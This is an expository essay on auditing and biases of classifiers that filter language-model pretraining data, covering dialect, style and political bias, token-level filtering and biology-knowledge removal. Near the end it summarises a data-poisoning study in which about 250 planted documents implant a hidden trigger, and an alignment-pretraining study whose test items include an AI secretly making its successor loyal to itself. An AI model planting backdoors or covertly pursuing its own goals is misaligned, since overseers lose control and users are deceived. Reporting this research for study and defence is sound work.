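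*Design-based supervised learning* helps when the labels feed into a further analysis, such as whether hostility varies with a page's age and source. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each document's label with a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R/π)(Y − g)

In this formula, Y is the human label, 1 for hostile and 0 for harmless, and g is a prediction of Y from the machine's label and other information. π is the document's chance of being selected for human reading, and R is 1 if people read it and 0 if they didn't.

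Suppose the prediction g is 0.3 for a document with a 1% chance of being selected for reading. If nobody reads it, its value stays at 0.3. If someone reads it and judges it hostile, the value becomes 0.3 + 100 × 0.7 = 70.3. For a hostile document, the average over many possible samples is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 70.3 = 1, the correct value. For a harmless document, the same calculation gives 0. The average is correct however bad the prediction is, but a better prediction makes the values vary less. A value of 70.3 is useless for deciding whether to delete a particular page, so the method corrects statistics about a corpus but not the labels used to filter it.

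Egami and colleagues tested the method with 100 human labels per dataset. On a toxicity dataset, the language model was right 57% of the time, and estimating the share of toxic texts from its labels alone gave an error of 35 percentage points. The corrected estimate had almost no bias, but its typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On misinformation, where the model was right 78% of the time, the typical error was 4.3 points, again compared with 5.0. Most of the improvement over the model's labels alone therefore came from having a random sample of human labels.

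*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) lists a simpler approach, which is to replace the machine's labels with human ones for the documents people have read and keep the rest. This can leave a bias, and replacing 4,000 labels out of 10 billion would change almost nothing.

### An audit a developer could run

The developer in the example could have people read 400 flagged documents and the 4,000 unflagged ones from the three bands. Before anyone starts, the developer writes down which results would lead to rejection, such as precision below 20% or recall below 80%, and whether the estimate or its whole interval has to pass. Morin and Marttinen Larsson required over 95% accuracy in each of three preliminary checks of 100 lines, and GPT-5 scored 98%, 98% and 100%. Together, the three checks are enough to show that accuracy is above 95%, but one would not have been, because a score of 98 out of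 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of 93%.

For a plain random sample, the developer can set the limit as a count of hostile documents. If the student flagged the same 180 million hostile documents with a recall of only 80%, about 0.48% of the unflagged documents would be hostile. Suppose people read 3,000 unflagged documents and the developer accepts the student if at most eight are hostile. A student with 80% recall would pass about 5% of the time, and the student in the example, which has 90% recall, would pass about 80% of the time. Rejecting fewer good students would take a larger sample.

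The developer sets these documents aside as a test sample and uses a separate sample to choose the rubric, teacher and threshold, as Karjus recommends and the NarraDolma researchers did. Anyone who changes the threshold after seeing the test results needs a new test sample.

Readers get the documents in random order, with the rubric but without the student's scores or the names of the bands. Someone who knows that a document comes from the lowest band will expect it to be harmless.

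Two people should read every document independently, because even rare mistakes by readers matter when the property is rare. If one reader wrongly calls 0.5% of harmless documents hostile, 4,700 unflagged documents will add about 23 false alarms to the ten real misses, and the estimated recall will drop from 90% to 73%. An expert should settle disagreements between the two readers.

The expert also needs to see some of the cases on which the two readers agree. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) studied Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled for personal attacks, with a separate panel's judgement as the standard. They estimated how the frequency of attacks differed between logged-in and anonymous editors. Combining two readers' labels gave a biased estimate, because both readers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult comments.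 Adding expert decisions on a quarter of the sampled comments removed nearly all the bias. Comments on which the readers disagreed were more likely to go to the experts, but every comment had some chance of review. The method can't correct the expert's own errors, so an expert who misreads a dialect will pass that error on.

Reading 4,400 documents twice takes about 147 hours at a minute per document, plus the expert's time. This is more than eight times as many documents as people read for JQL, but checking them costs little compared with using 512 GPUs for a week to label a corpus.

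People need to do a new check for each new crawl, even if the student stays the same. If only 0.5% of the new documents are hostile, precision falls from 27% to 8% even though the student's error rates haven't changed. Reading 100 flagged documents would be enough to notice the drop. If the teacher or rubric changes, people need to repeat the whole audit, because the new student may miss different documents.

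## Which errors are systematic

Two annotators with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage. For example, two quality filters might each wrongly discard 100,000 of the million pages they should keep, a recall of 90%. Of those million pages, 100,000 are in a minority dialect. One filter discards a tenth of every kind of page, which leaves a slightly smaller corpus with the same mix. The other discards half of the dialect pages and about one in eighteen of the rest, which cuts the dialect's share from 10% to 5.6%. Running that filter on more text won't help, because it will discard the same kind of page again.

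A systematic error may come from the teacher, as when Llama gave harmless pages high harm scores, or from a shortcut that the student learns from correct labels. If most of the good explanations in the student's training sample read like an encyclopedia, the student can match most of the labels by scoring style rather than the quality of the explanation. Correcting this shortcut requires different training examples, such as chatty forum posts that explain something well and encyclopedic pages that explain little.

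### Wikipedia style and educational value

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, looked for this shortcut by having Qwen 2.5-72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told the model to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within about 10% of the original length.

Three student classifiers then scored both versions. One was FineWeb-Edu's, and the other two were NVIDIA classifiers from the Nemotron-CC project, named after their teachers. The last column below gives the share of documents that scored 2 or less in the original but reached the threshold of 3 after rewriting.

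| Student | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Passed only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral teacher | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron teacher | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives the FineWeb-Edu figure as about 7%. A change of 0.3 points matters because FineWeb-Edu's student passed only 7.5% of the pages in Hugging Face's own test, so letting in another 6% of the pages would nearly double the amount of text it keeps. All three students use the same embedding model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used different ones.

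A cheerful review of a tea with chocolate chips scored 0.52. Rewritten under the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea", it scored 2.76, high enough to be kept in FineWeb-Edu. Rewriting also raised the score of a post inviting readers to reply to a haiku, from −0.04 to 1.79, but barely changed the score of a lesson on binary code, which went from 4.17 to 4.15.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb into 26 domains, took 20,000 documents from each, and found that rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu score in all 26. In books and literature, about three quarters of the rewritten documents scored above a threshold close to the originals' median.

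Some of the increase is legitimate. Under FineWeb-Edu's rubric, a 2-point page may have an "incoherent writing style", while a 4-point page should have a "clear and consistent writing style", so a muddled page that becomes clear should score higher. The rewriting model also sometimes broke its instructions, as when it ended the binary lesson with a new sentence recommending the lesson to educators. But a rewritten tea review is still not school material, so clearer writing doesn't justify a higher score for it.

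To see whether the errors came from the teacher, the researchers had three people rate each of 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's rubric. The human ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of FineWeb-Edu's teacher. This suggests that the student was trained on labels that were already too high for pages like these.

The gap between the teacher's scores and the human ratings can't be used to estimate how much the teacher overrates web pages in general, because the researchers chose documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, which are the most likely to have misleading labels. They also balanced the sample so that each teacher score was equally common. This exaggerates the gap, because high scores are rare in FineWeb and a page with a top score is more likely to have received too many points than too few. The raters were master's students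 on a language-processing course, and the paper does not report how well they agreed with each other.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report the before-and-after comparison only for the students, so it is still unclear how much of the preference for Wikipedia style came from Llama and how much arose in the students. Having the teacher score both versions of each document would be a more direct test.

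### Whose text the filters remove

Researchers noticed such preferences well before large models became the usual teachers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter, a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from ordinary web text. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

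Each of these effects was small. For instance, a doubling of local house prices was associated with a one percentage point rise in a newspaper's average score. Topic and length had larger effects. An opinion piece about the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and doubling the length of a piece added 9 points. The filter also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites. When it scored essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did.

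*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to work out who had written them, then applied ten filters for quality or for English. Many of the quality filters in effect selected by topic. Those trained on news and Wikipedia tended to keep the pages of news correspondents and discard those of estate agents and home inspectors. One English detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe, partly because many of the Asian pages mixed English with another language. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, nearly every filter favoured individuals over organisations. The individuals' pages were longer and less repetitive.

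*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested how 16 filters, including FineWeb-Edu's student classifier, score African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar. On text from Common Crawl, 13 of the 16 filters scored it lower than mainstream White English. African American Language made up about 0.03% of the documents in a sample of FineWeb and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, a roughly thirtyfold drop.

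The drop probably overstates the loss of real African American writing. The researchers found the documents with an automatic dialect detector trained on tweets. Three speakers of the dialect read some of the texts it had picked out of C4, an older web corpus. They found features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts with the lowest confidence scores and 23% of those with the highest. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or the names of rappers, which a good filter should remove. In the comparison of filters, the African American texts were also about a third shorter on average, and many filters favour long documents.

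A further limitation of all three studies is that they show which pages a filter removes or scores low, but mostly not which of those decisions are mistakes. A filter for school material, for example, should remove estate agents' pages. To establish that a filter penalises the writer rather than the content, researchers have to hold the content fixed.

### Dialect and names in the teacher's labels

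Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, did this with 35 short texts. Each had two versions with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English, another name for the dialect that Deas and colleagues studied. Nineteen language models answered yes-or-no questions about each version. The table shows how much more or less often they answered yes for the dialect version.

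| Question | Average difference, percentage points | Models with a difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

"Professional" is partly a matter of convention, so some human readers would also answer "no" more often for the dialect version. The results for anger and toxicity are harder to excuse, because the two versions make the same statements. The 19 models include GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the teachers of HarmFormer and of SafeLM's harm classifier. Language models share many errors, and these 19 models came from nine organisations, so replacing the teacher or pooling several teachers probably won't remove the bias. The test used only 35 texts, all adapted to the dialect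 from a list of its features, so the size of the gaps on ordinary web pages is uncertain.

Names had much weaker effects than dialect. Törnberg inserted different first names into 211 short biographies and found that Black names raised the share of "aggressive" labels by an average of 1.2 points, but the increase was statistically significant for only one model. On hiring, the bias favoured Black names by 3 points and Arab names by 8. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the form of discrimination that auditors most often look for. A developer who tested a teacher only by swapping names could conclude that it was fair, or even too generous, and miss the much larger effect of dialect.

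Comparing the labels with human labels may not reveal systematic errors either. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers trained on human labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. People became less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect. An audit can therefore count a biased label as correct if its readers don't know which dialect a tweet is in.

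Related biases appear in other kinds of models and labels. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. The models' accuracy was 4% lower on average for texts in African American Language. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that comments aimed at gay people generally had to be worse than other comments before language models would label them hateful. A corpus filter with that bias would leave in more abuse of gay people than of other groups.

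Some evidence also suggests that language models' labels don't consistently favour the views of particular demographic groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models with human annotators whose gender, education and, in most cases, race were known. On four sets of texts that people had rated for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, the estimated chance that a model agreed with an annotator from a given group was always between 46% and 55%. The groups that models agreed with more also changed from one set to another. Agreement depended far more on how much people disagreed about a text than on their demographic group.

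This is compatible with the dialect results. Brown and colleagues studied whether the models agree more with some readers than others, while Törnberg studied whether they treat some writers worse. A model could agree equally often with Black and White readers and still give higher toxicity scores to texts in one dialect.

### Political text

In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), people had labelled 67.5% of a set of tweets about abortion as opposed to it. Two of the models tested each labelled 43.9% as opposed, and another labelled 27.9%. All three models labelled many of the opposing tweets as taking no stance. Anyone who relied on their labels would wrongly conclude that opposing tweets were a minority of the set. The pattern held under all four versions of the prompt, though the researchers don't claim that it applies to other political topics.

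Information about a text's source can also change its label. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes an experiment that added the names of Austrian parties to political statements. Models judged the same statement more positively when it carried a left-wing party's name and more negatively when it carried a right-wing party's name. In an earlier study of human coders, only the names of the parties furthest from the centre had such an effect.

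In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements, each under ten descriptions of its source. All four agreed less when the author was described as "a person from China". The Chinese model, from DeepSeek, had the largest drop, about 6 points overall and 24 on international politics. It rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was Chinese, explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position. The study didn't test corpus labelling, but a similar bias could affect labels because web pages often name their author or publisher. Hiding those names from the teacher is an easy precaution when the label doesn't depend on them.

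A better rubric can remove some of these errors. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) labelled German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants, as opposed to criticism of immigration policy. When prompted with a single question, GPT-5.2 flagged 62% of the comments about welfare and economic competition, 29 percentage points more than people did. It seems to have treated almost any negative comment that touched on immigration as hostile.

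The researchers then split the question in two. The model first decided whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, then whether it portrayed those groups negatively. The share of comments it flagged fell to 34%, within one percentage point of the human figure.

The new prompt didn't work for every topic. GPT-5.2 still flagged 49 percentage points more of the comments about border control than people did, and Qwen3.5 flagged 55 points more. These errors barely changed the overall scores, so a developer who looked only at those scores would miss that each model was wrong about roughly half or more of the comments on this topic.

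Hakimi and colleagues also found that small student models trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels mostly did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the labelling cost. But the models trained on GPT-5.2 labels were more confident when they were wrong. Depending on the base model, they made 11% to 30% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for the models trained on human labels. A cascade that sends only uncertain documents to a stronger model would never recheck those errors.

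### Carrying an English filter into other languages

In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) found no sign that a quality filter that learned its standards from English pages damages a model's knowledge of other cultures. Such damage might be expected if quality filters favour a particular kind of writing.

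Qwen3-32B translated about 5 million web documents in 100 languages into English, and FineWeb-Edu's student classifier scored the translations. A new multilingual student then learned to predict these scores from the original text. It was tested by training language models on the top 10% of pages in each language. The baseline was the multilingual classifier of Turki and colleagues, which had learned from curated text in many languages.

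The table gives the percentage of correct answers on INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge, and CulturalBench, which tests cultural knowledge. The INCLUDE scores come from 1-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch in one language, and the CulturalBench scores come from 8-billion-parameter multilingual models.

| Language or country | INCLUDE, Turki's classifier | INCLUDE, adapted FineWeb-Edu | CulturalBench, Turki's classifier | CulturalBench, adapted FineWeb-Edu |
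|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese / China | 35.8 | 33.6 | 54.2 | 57.6 |
| Japanese / Japan | 34.5 | 36.5 | 79.2 | 71.7 |
| French / France | 39.4 | 41.5 | 64.3 | 57.1 |
| Portuguese / Brazil | 31.4 | 32.3 | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| Average (all countries for CulturalBench) | 35.3 | 36.0 | 61.4 | 61.6 |

The averages are almost the same. Multilingual models trained on the filtered text also scored slightly higher on INCLUDE, at all three sizes tested, than models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-2 without a quality classifier. This result is good evidence against a large loss of regional knowledge. The drops for Japan and France on CulturalBench may be noise. The Japanese scores are consistent with a set of 53 questions, which would make the drop four answers.

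The CulturalBench result offers only limited reassurance, however. The 8-billion-parameter model had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before the researchers added 63 billion tokens of filtered text, so the filter chose less than 1% of its training data. The result also compares the filter with another quality filter, so it would not reveal a preference that both share. Sabolčec and colleagues say that the adaptation adds no bias provided that the English classifier and the embedding model have none. The preference for Wikipedia style is a reason to doubt that FineWeb-Edu's student classifier meets this condition.

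Multiple-choice benchmarks mostly test whether a model knows facts about a place. They can miss the loss of informal writing, regional dialects or minority opinions from the pretraining text, because a model can learn the date of a festival from an encyclopedia without reading anything by the people who celebrate it.

The researchers also checked whether their student model had learned the right criteria by comparing its scores for web pages with its scores for machine-written encyclopedia articles. It generally scored the articles higher, which they count as a success, but a model that scored text only on how encyclopedic its style was would also have scored them higher.

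Scores were lower in languages missing from the student's training data. Taking the top 10% of each language prevents these lower scores from shrinking a language's share of the corpus, but a single threshold for all languages would remove far more text from some than from others.

### Tests that reveal a shortcut

The most informative test is the one with paired texts. For each document, the developer subtracts the score of the original from the score of the restyled version. The average of these differences is the shift, and its margin of error is

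margin = 1.96 × s_d / √n

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.8, s_d is √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.63, and 400 pairs give a margin of 0.06. Comparing 400 encyclopedic pages with 400 unrelated forum posts would give a margin of 0.14, and any difference between them could be due to their content.

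If people, the teacher and the student all score the same pairs of original and restyled pages, their scores show where an error comes from. Suppose restyling raises people's scores by 0.10, the teacher's by 0.25 and the student's by 0.30. Then 0.10 of the student's shift is probably a real improvement in the pages, 0.15 comes from the teacher, and the student adds 0.05. People need to score only a sample of the pairs, without knowing which version is the original.

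It is worth adding a control in which a model paraphrases each document in its original style, to test whether the student classifiers score text higher just because a model wrote it. A second useful control is to have the model rewrite good textbook pages as forum posts. If the textbook pages' scores fall by about as much as ordinary pages' scores rise when rewritten in Wikipedia style, style is more likely to be the problem than something the rewriting added.

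Restyling can't cover every difference between groups of writers, so developers also need error rates for each group. These should be measured on posts that people, including speakers of the dialect in question, have judged harmless. If a student flags 10% of the harmless posts in one dialect and 5% of other harmless posts, it is treating the dialect as evidence of hostility. Flag rates across all posts are not enough to show this. If the student flags 12% of all posts in the dialect and 6% of other posts, the dialect posts may really be more hostile.

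For length and source, a developer can fit a regression to documents that people have scored:

student's score = a + b × human score + c × log₂(length) + source effect

If the student scores only the intended property, c and the source effects should be close to zero. With c = 0.1, a page four times as long gets an extra 0.2 points for the same human score. A small positive c isn't conclusive evidence of length bias, because if longer pages are better and the human scores are noisy, c will partly reflect quality that the human scores don't capture. A cleaner check is to score the same page with and without its last few paragraphs, using pages where these add nothing to the quality.

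Source effects matter most when one source supplied most of the examples of a property. SafeLM's developers, for instance, could give their harm classifier threats in formal business English and friendly posts full of slang to check whether it treats informality as toxic.

All of these tests check that the score stays the same when it should, so a student that gave every page a 2 would pass them. An annotator that measures the property must also change its score when the property changes and the style doesn't. Swapping "evaporation" and "condensation" throughout a page on the water cycle keeps the style but makes the explanation wrong, so the page's educational score should fall. A threat in the writer's own voice should get a higher harm score than a news report that quotes it word for word. If restyling a page moves the student's score by 0.3 on average, and making its explanation wrong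 moves it by 0.1, the student mostly measures style, however well it agrees with its teacher.

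## What label errors do when documents are removed

Suppose the developer deletes every document that the student in the earlier example flags as hostile. Suppose also that 3% of the harmless documents are in one dialect, and that half of the false flags are on documents in that dialect.

| | Before | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Harmless, in the dialect | 294 | 245 | 49 |
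| Harmless, other | 9,506 | 245 | 9,261 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 | 9,330 |

Filtering removes 83% of the harmless documents in the dialect, compared with 2.6% of other harmless documents, so the dialect's share of harmless documents falls from 3% to 0.5%. This loss is easy to miss in the overall figures, which look good because filtering cuts hostile text from 2% of the corpus to 0.21% and removes only 5% of harmless documents.

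### Why the two kinds of error do different damage

The harm from missed documents depends on how many examples a model needs to learn something. Suppose a dangerous fact appears in 20 documents and the filter has a recall of 90%. If its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the documents survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With a recall of 98%, the chance is still 33%. However, the average number of surviving documents is only 2 at 90% recall and 0.4 at 98%, and a model usually needs more than a couple of mentions to learn a fact reliably.

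Systematic misses are worse for this kind of knowledge. If the filter misses all forum posts, all 20 copies of a fact that circulates mainly on forums may stay in the training data. The pattern of misses probably matters less for a general tendency such as hostility, because a model learns much the same thing from one insult as from another.

A wrongly deleted document matters if nothing similar remains, so the main loss here is the dialect. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, 49 million of the dialect documents would remain, enough for a model to learn a good deal of the dialect. But these are the documents that the student scored as least like hostile text, so they may be unusually formal or bland. Repeating each one six times would restore the dialect's share of the corpus but not its variety.

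Later training can also discourage a model from repeating insults it learned from documents the filter missed, but it can't restore the dialect unless someone finds more text written in it.

### Medical text, token by token

Even a correctly labelled document can contain passages that the developer wanted to remove. GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026) give this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to explain why they label individual tokens.

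They tried to stop models from learning medicine while keeping related knowledge such as biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous subjects, which are too hard for small models to learn. They labelled their training sample using internal features of Google's Gemma 2 9B that respond to medical content. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of about 600 such features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then trained a 224-million-parameter student that reads text in both directions to reproduce these labels across FineWeb-Edu.

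Rathi and Radford's strictest version of token filtering replaces each medical token with a placeholder and doesn't train the model to predict it. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. With both methods, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew as the models got larger.

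The document classifier was a weaker filter than the token classifier, despite its higher F1 (0.94 against 0.89). The two scores come from different reference labels, so they aren't strictly comparable. Filtering by document can also leave unwanted text in the data even when the label is correct, such as a paragraph about antibiotics in an article about cheese.

Rathi and Radford also damaged their labels on purpose, by flipping a random share r of them. If the classifier is right about a share a of the tokens, the error rate after flipping is

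1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Their classifier had an error rate of 11%, so a = 0.89, and flipping one label in ten raises the rate to about 19%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, small increases in an already low error rate made filtering much less effective. Once the labels were bad, further errors made less difference. A small improvement to a good classifier can therefore be worth more than a similar improvement to a bad one.

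A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Aggressive filters removed nearly all the medical text and much of everything else. Larger models could still learn the other subjects from what remained, though less well than with a lighter filter. This suits a developer with text and compute to spare, but it would be disastrous for the dialect in the example, because the false flags are concentrated there.

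Poor labels also affected token-level and document-level students differently. Rathi and Radford had a weak classifier with 13 million parameters label text for the 224-million-parameter student. The token-level student was more accurate than its teacher, but the document-level student was consistently worse, so a student does not always correct its teacher's mistakes. Students in JQL did outperform their teachers, but those teachers were large models.

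The random flips come closest to a direct experiment on label errors, but they don't test what happens when the errors are concentrated in one kind of text. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### A staged filter for dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* tested document filtering on larger models and a more sensitive subject. The researchers, led by Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper, wanted 6.9-billion-parameter models to lack biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They measured this with questions about related but harmless knowledge, such as methods for altering viruses.

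To build a blocklist, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the target subjects, then kept 6,178 that were much more typical of these papers than of general biology. Any document with at least two of the terms went to a ModernBERT classifier, which made the final decision. In the stricter version of the filter, the blocklist alone was enough to delete a document.

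On test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on scientific papers and 44% when the test included web pages. More than a third of the test documents contained the target knowledge, so these figures are a poor guide to precision on the web. The blocklist flagged 8.4% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. If 1% of those pretraining documents contained the target knowledge, at least seven in eight of the deletions would have been mistakes.

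The researchers could apply either version of the filter to the main phase of training, on 500 billion tokens, and to the final phase, on 50 billion tokens of more scientific text. The table gives average accuracy on two formats of the biology questions and on four general tests. Guessing would score about 25% on the biology questions.

| Main phase | Final phase | Dangerous biology | General tests |
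|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | Blocklist alone | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist alone | Blocklist and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist alone | 31.0% | 56.2% |

All four filters removed most of the measurable knowledge, and the differences between them on the biology questions could easily be due to chance. Adding the classifier in the final phase cut the share of documents deleted from 9.4% to 5.0% without a clear increase in dangerous knowledge, so the blocklist's extra deletions had little benefit. They also did little harm to the general scores, though such tests can miss the loss of a dialect or a small field of research.

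The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models twice on the 24,453 papers in their collection of dangerous-biology text, for a total of 305 million tokens. The models still showed substantial resistance to learning the material. This is good evidence that a few missed papers would not have restored the knowledge at this scale. It doesn't apply to information that the model can look up, since the filtered models used dangerous information well when it was in the prompt.

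Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour. The researchers also tested models from the SafeLM project and found that those trained on filtered text were not consistently harder to make harmful through further training. They suggest that a model learns a precise fact from a small set of documents, so removing those documents can prevent it from learning the fact. A tendency such as complying with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. If this is right, higher recall is worth the effort for a filter that targets pathogens but not for one that targets rudeness.

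### When a few hundred documents are enough

Deliberately planted documents are an exception to the reassuring results above. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported that about 250 documents could plant a hidden trigger in a language model, a phrase that made the model produce gibberish when it appeared in a prompt. The number needed was about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

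A filter's recall is therefore a poor measure of protection from such an attack. If a corpus contains 200 million hostile documents, a filter with a recall of 99.99% still misses 20,000 of them. However, each of these ordinary documents has much less effect than a planted one, because hostile web pages vary widely and billions of civil pages surround them. The planted documents all teach the same response to a phrase that occurs nowhere else, so nothing in the corpus contradicts them.

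### Removing text about AI, or adding better text

Many web pages describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training on such text makes a language model more likely to behave that way.

The researchers identified text about AI with a blocklist instead of a teacher and student. Some terms, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "large language models", were enough alone to delete a document. Other words counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The researchers wanted the list to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of non-human intelligences in conflict with people while deleting less than 10% of the text. The final list flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data.

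The filter clearly removed a lot of text it shouldn't have. One deleted document is a podcast transcript. Most of it advertises a course on professional networking, and then a guest remarks that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species. The filter's list of terms includes "transformer", the name of a standard language model design, which presumably also removes pages about the electricity grid.

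Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the ordinary text and another on the filtered text, repeating documents to make up for the deleted ones. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, including news stories, research papers and science fiction. AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one model and well in those added for the other.

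To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action for an AI. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. About two thirds of the questions came from articles and podcasts on AI safety, and the machine-written training documents covered the same situations. The rest came from a textbook, and no training documents were written for them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

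| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, which is some evidence that it can change a model's tendencies. Adding good examples helped far more, and the improvement carried over to the textbook questions. The benefit lasted after every model had the same training as an assistant. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one that had seen good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

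However, the models that saw good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. Further training on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four models misbehave broadly, whatever their pretraining. Tice and colleagues also measured the benefit by having models choose between two written options, which is quite different from acting with real tools. They trained only one model of each kind, so the results don't show how much chance contributed.

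### Could labelling errors explain the gap?

The rate of bad choices was 22 points higher with filtering than with good examples added, and a better filter might have closed some of that gap. The blocklist must have missed some stories about dangerous AI. The researchers designed it using 230 documents and aimed for perfect recall on those same documents, so its recall on new documents is probably lower.

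But missed stories probably don't account for most of the gap. Adding roughly 5.5 billion tokens about badly behaved AI raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones, and the blocklist presumably missed much less text than that. The missed text could still matter if the first few examples have the largest effect, which this experiment can't rule out.

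Tice and colleagues also trained a model on filtered text with the good examples added, and it did about as well as the one trained on unfiltered text with the same examples. If leftover bad examples had been the main obstacle, removing most of them should have helped here too, but the rate was already near 9%, which left little room for improvement.

Wrongly deleted text is a more promising explanation. The blocklist removed documents mainly by topic, so it deleted accounts of AI systems behaving well along with accounts of them behaving badly. The filtered model therefore learned little about how an AI should act in a difficult situation. An annotator that labelled how each document portrays AI could have deleted the bad portrayals and kept the good ones. Nobody has trained a model on text filtered this way. It would probably score better than 31%, but I would not expect it to reach 9%,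 because the researchers had about 2,800 good examples written for each article question, and ordinary web text contains nothing so targeted.

### What wrongly deleted text costs

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), by Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind, is the classic study of this problem. In one of the methods they tested, they removed web pages that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored as toxic, and trained a language model on the rest. The model's output then scored as less toxic on the same kind of automatic measure. But the methods they tested also made models worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. Human raters often disagreed with the score when they read output that still scored as highly toxic.

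Later work has confirmed parts of this. Deas and colleagues found that most filters score African American Language lower, but they did not train models on the filtered text. Rathi and Radford did, and found that removing medical text caused some loss of knowledge in biology, the nearest subject, but no noticeable loss in more distant ones. For the same reduction in medical ability, deleting documents reduced knowledge of biology more than deleting tokens did. This fits the general pattern that false flags do the most damage near the boundary of the property.

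Nobody seems to have repeated the dialect measurement on a large modern model trained on text that a distilled classifier had filtered. A developer could do this without much difficulty by training one model on filtered text and another on a random selection of the same size, then comparing their bits per byte on harmless writing in several dialects.

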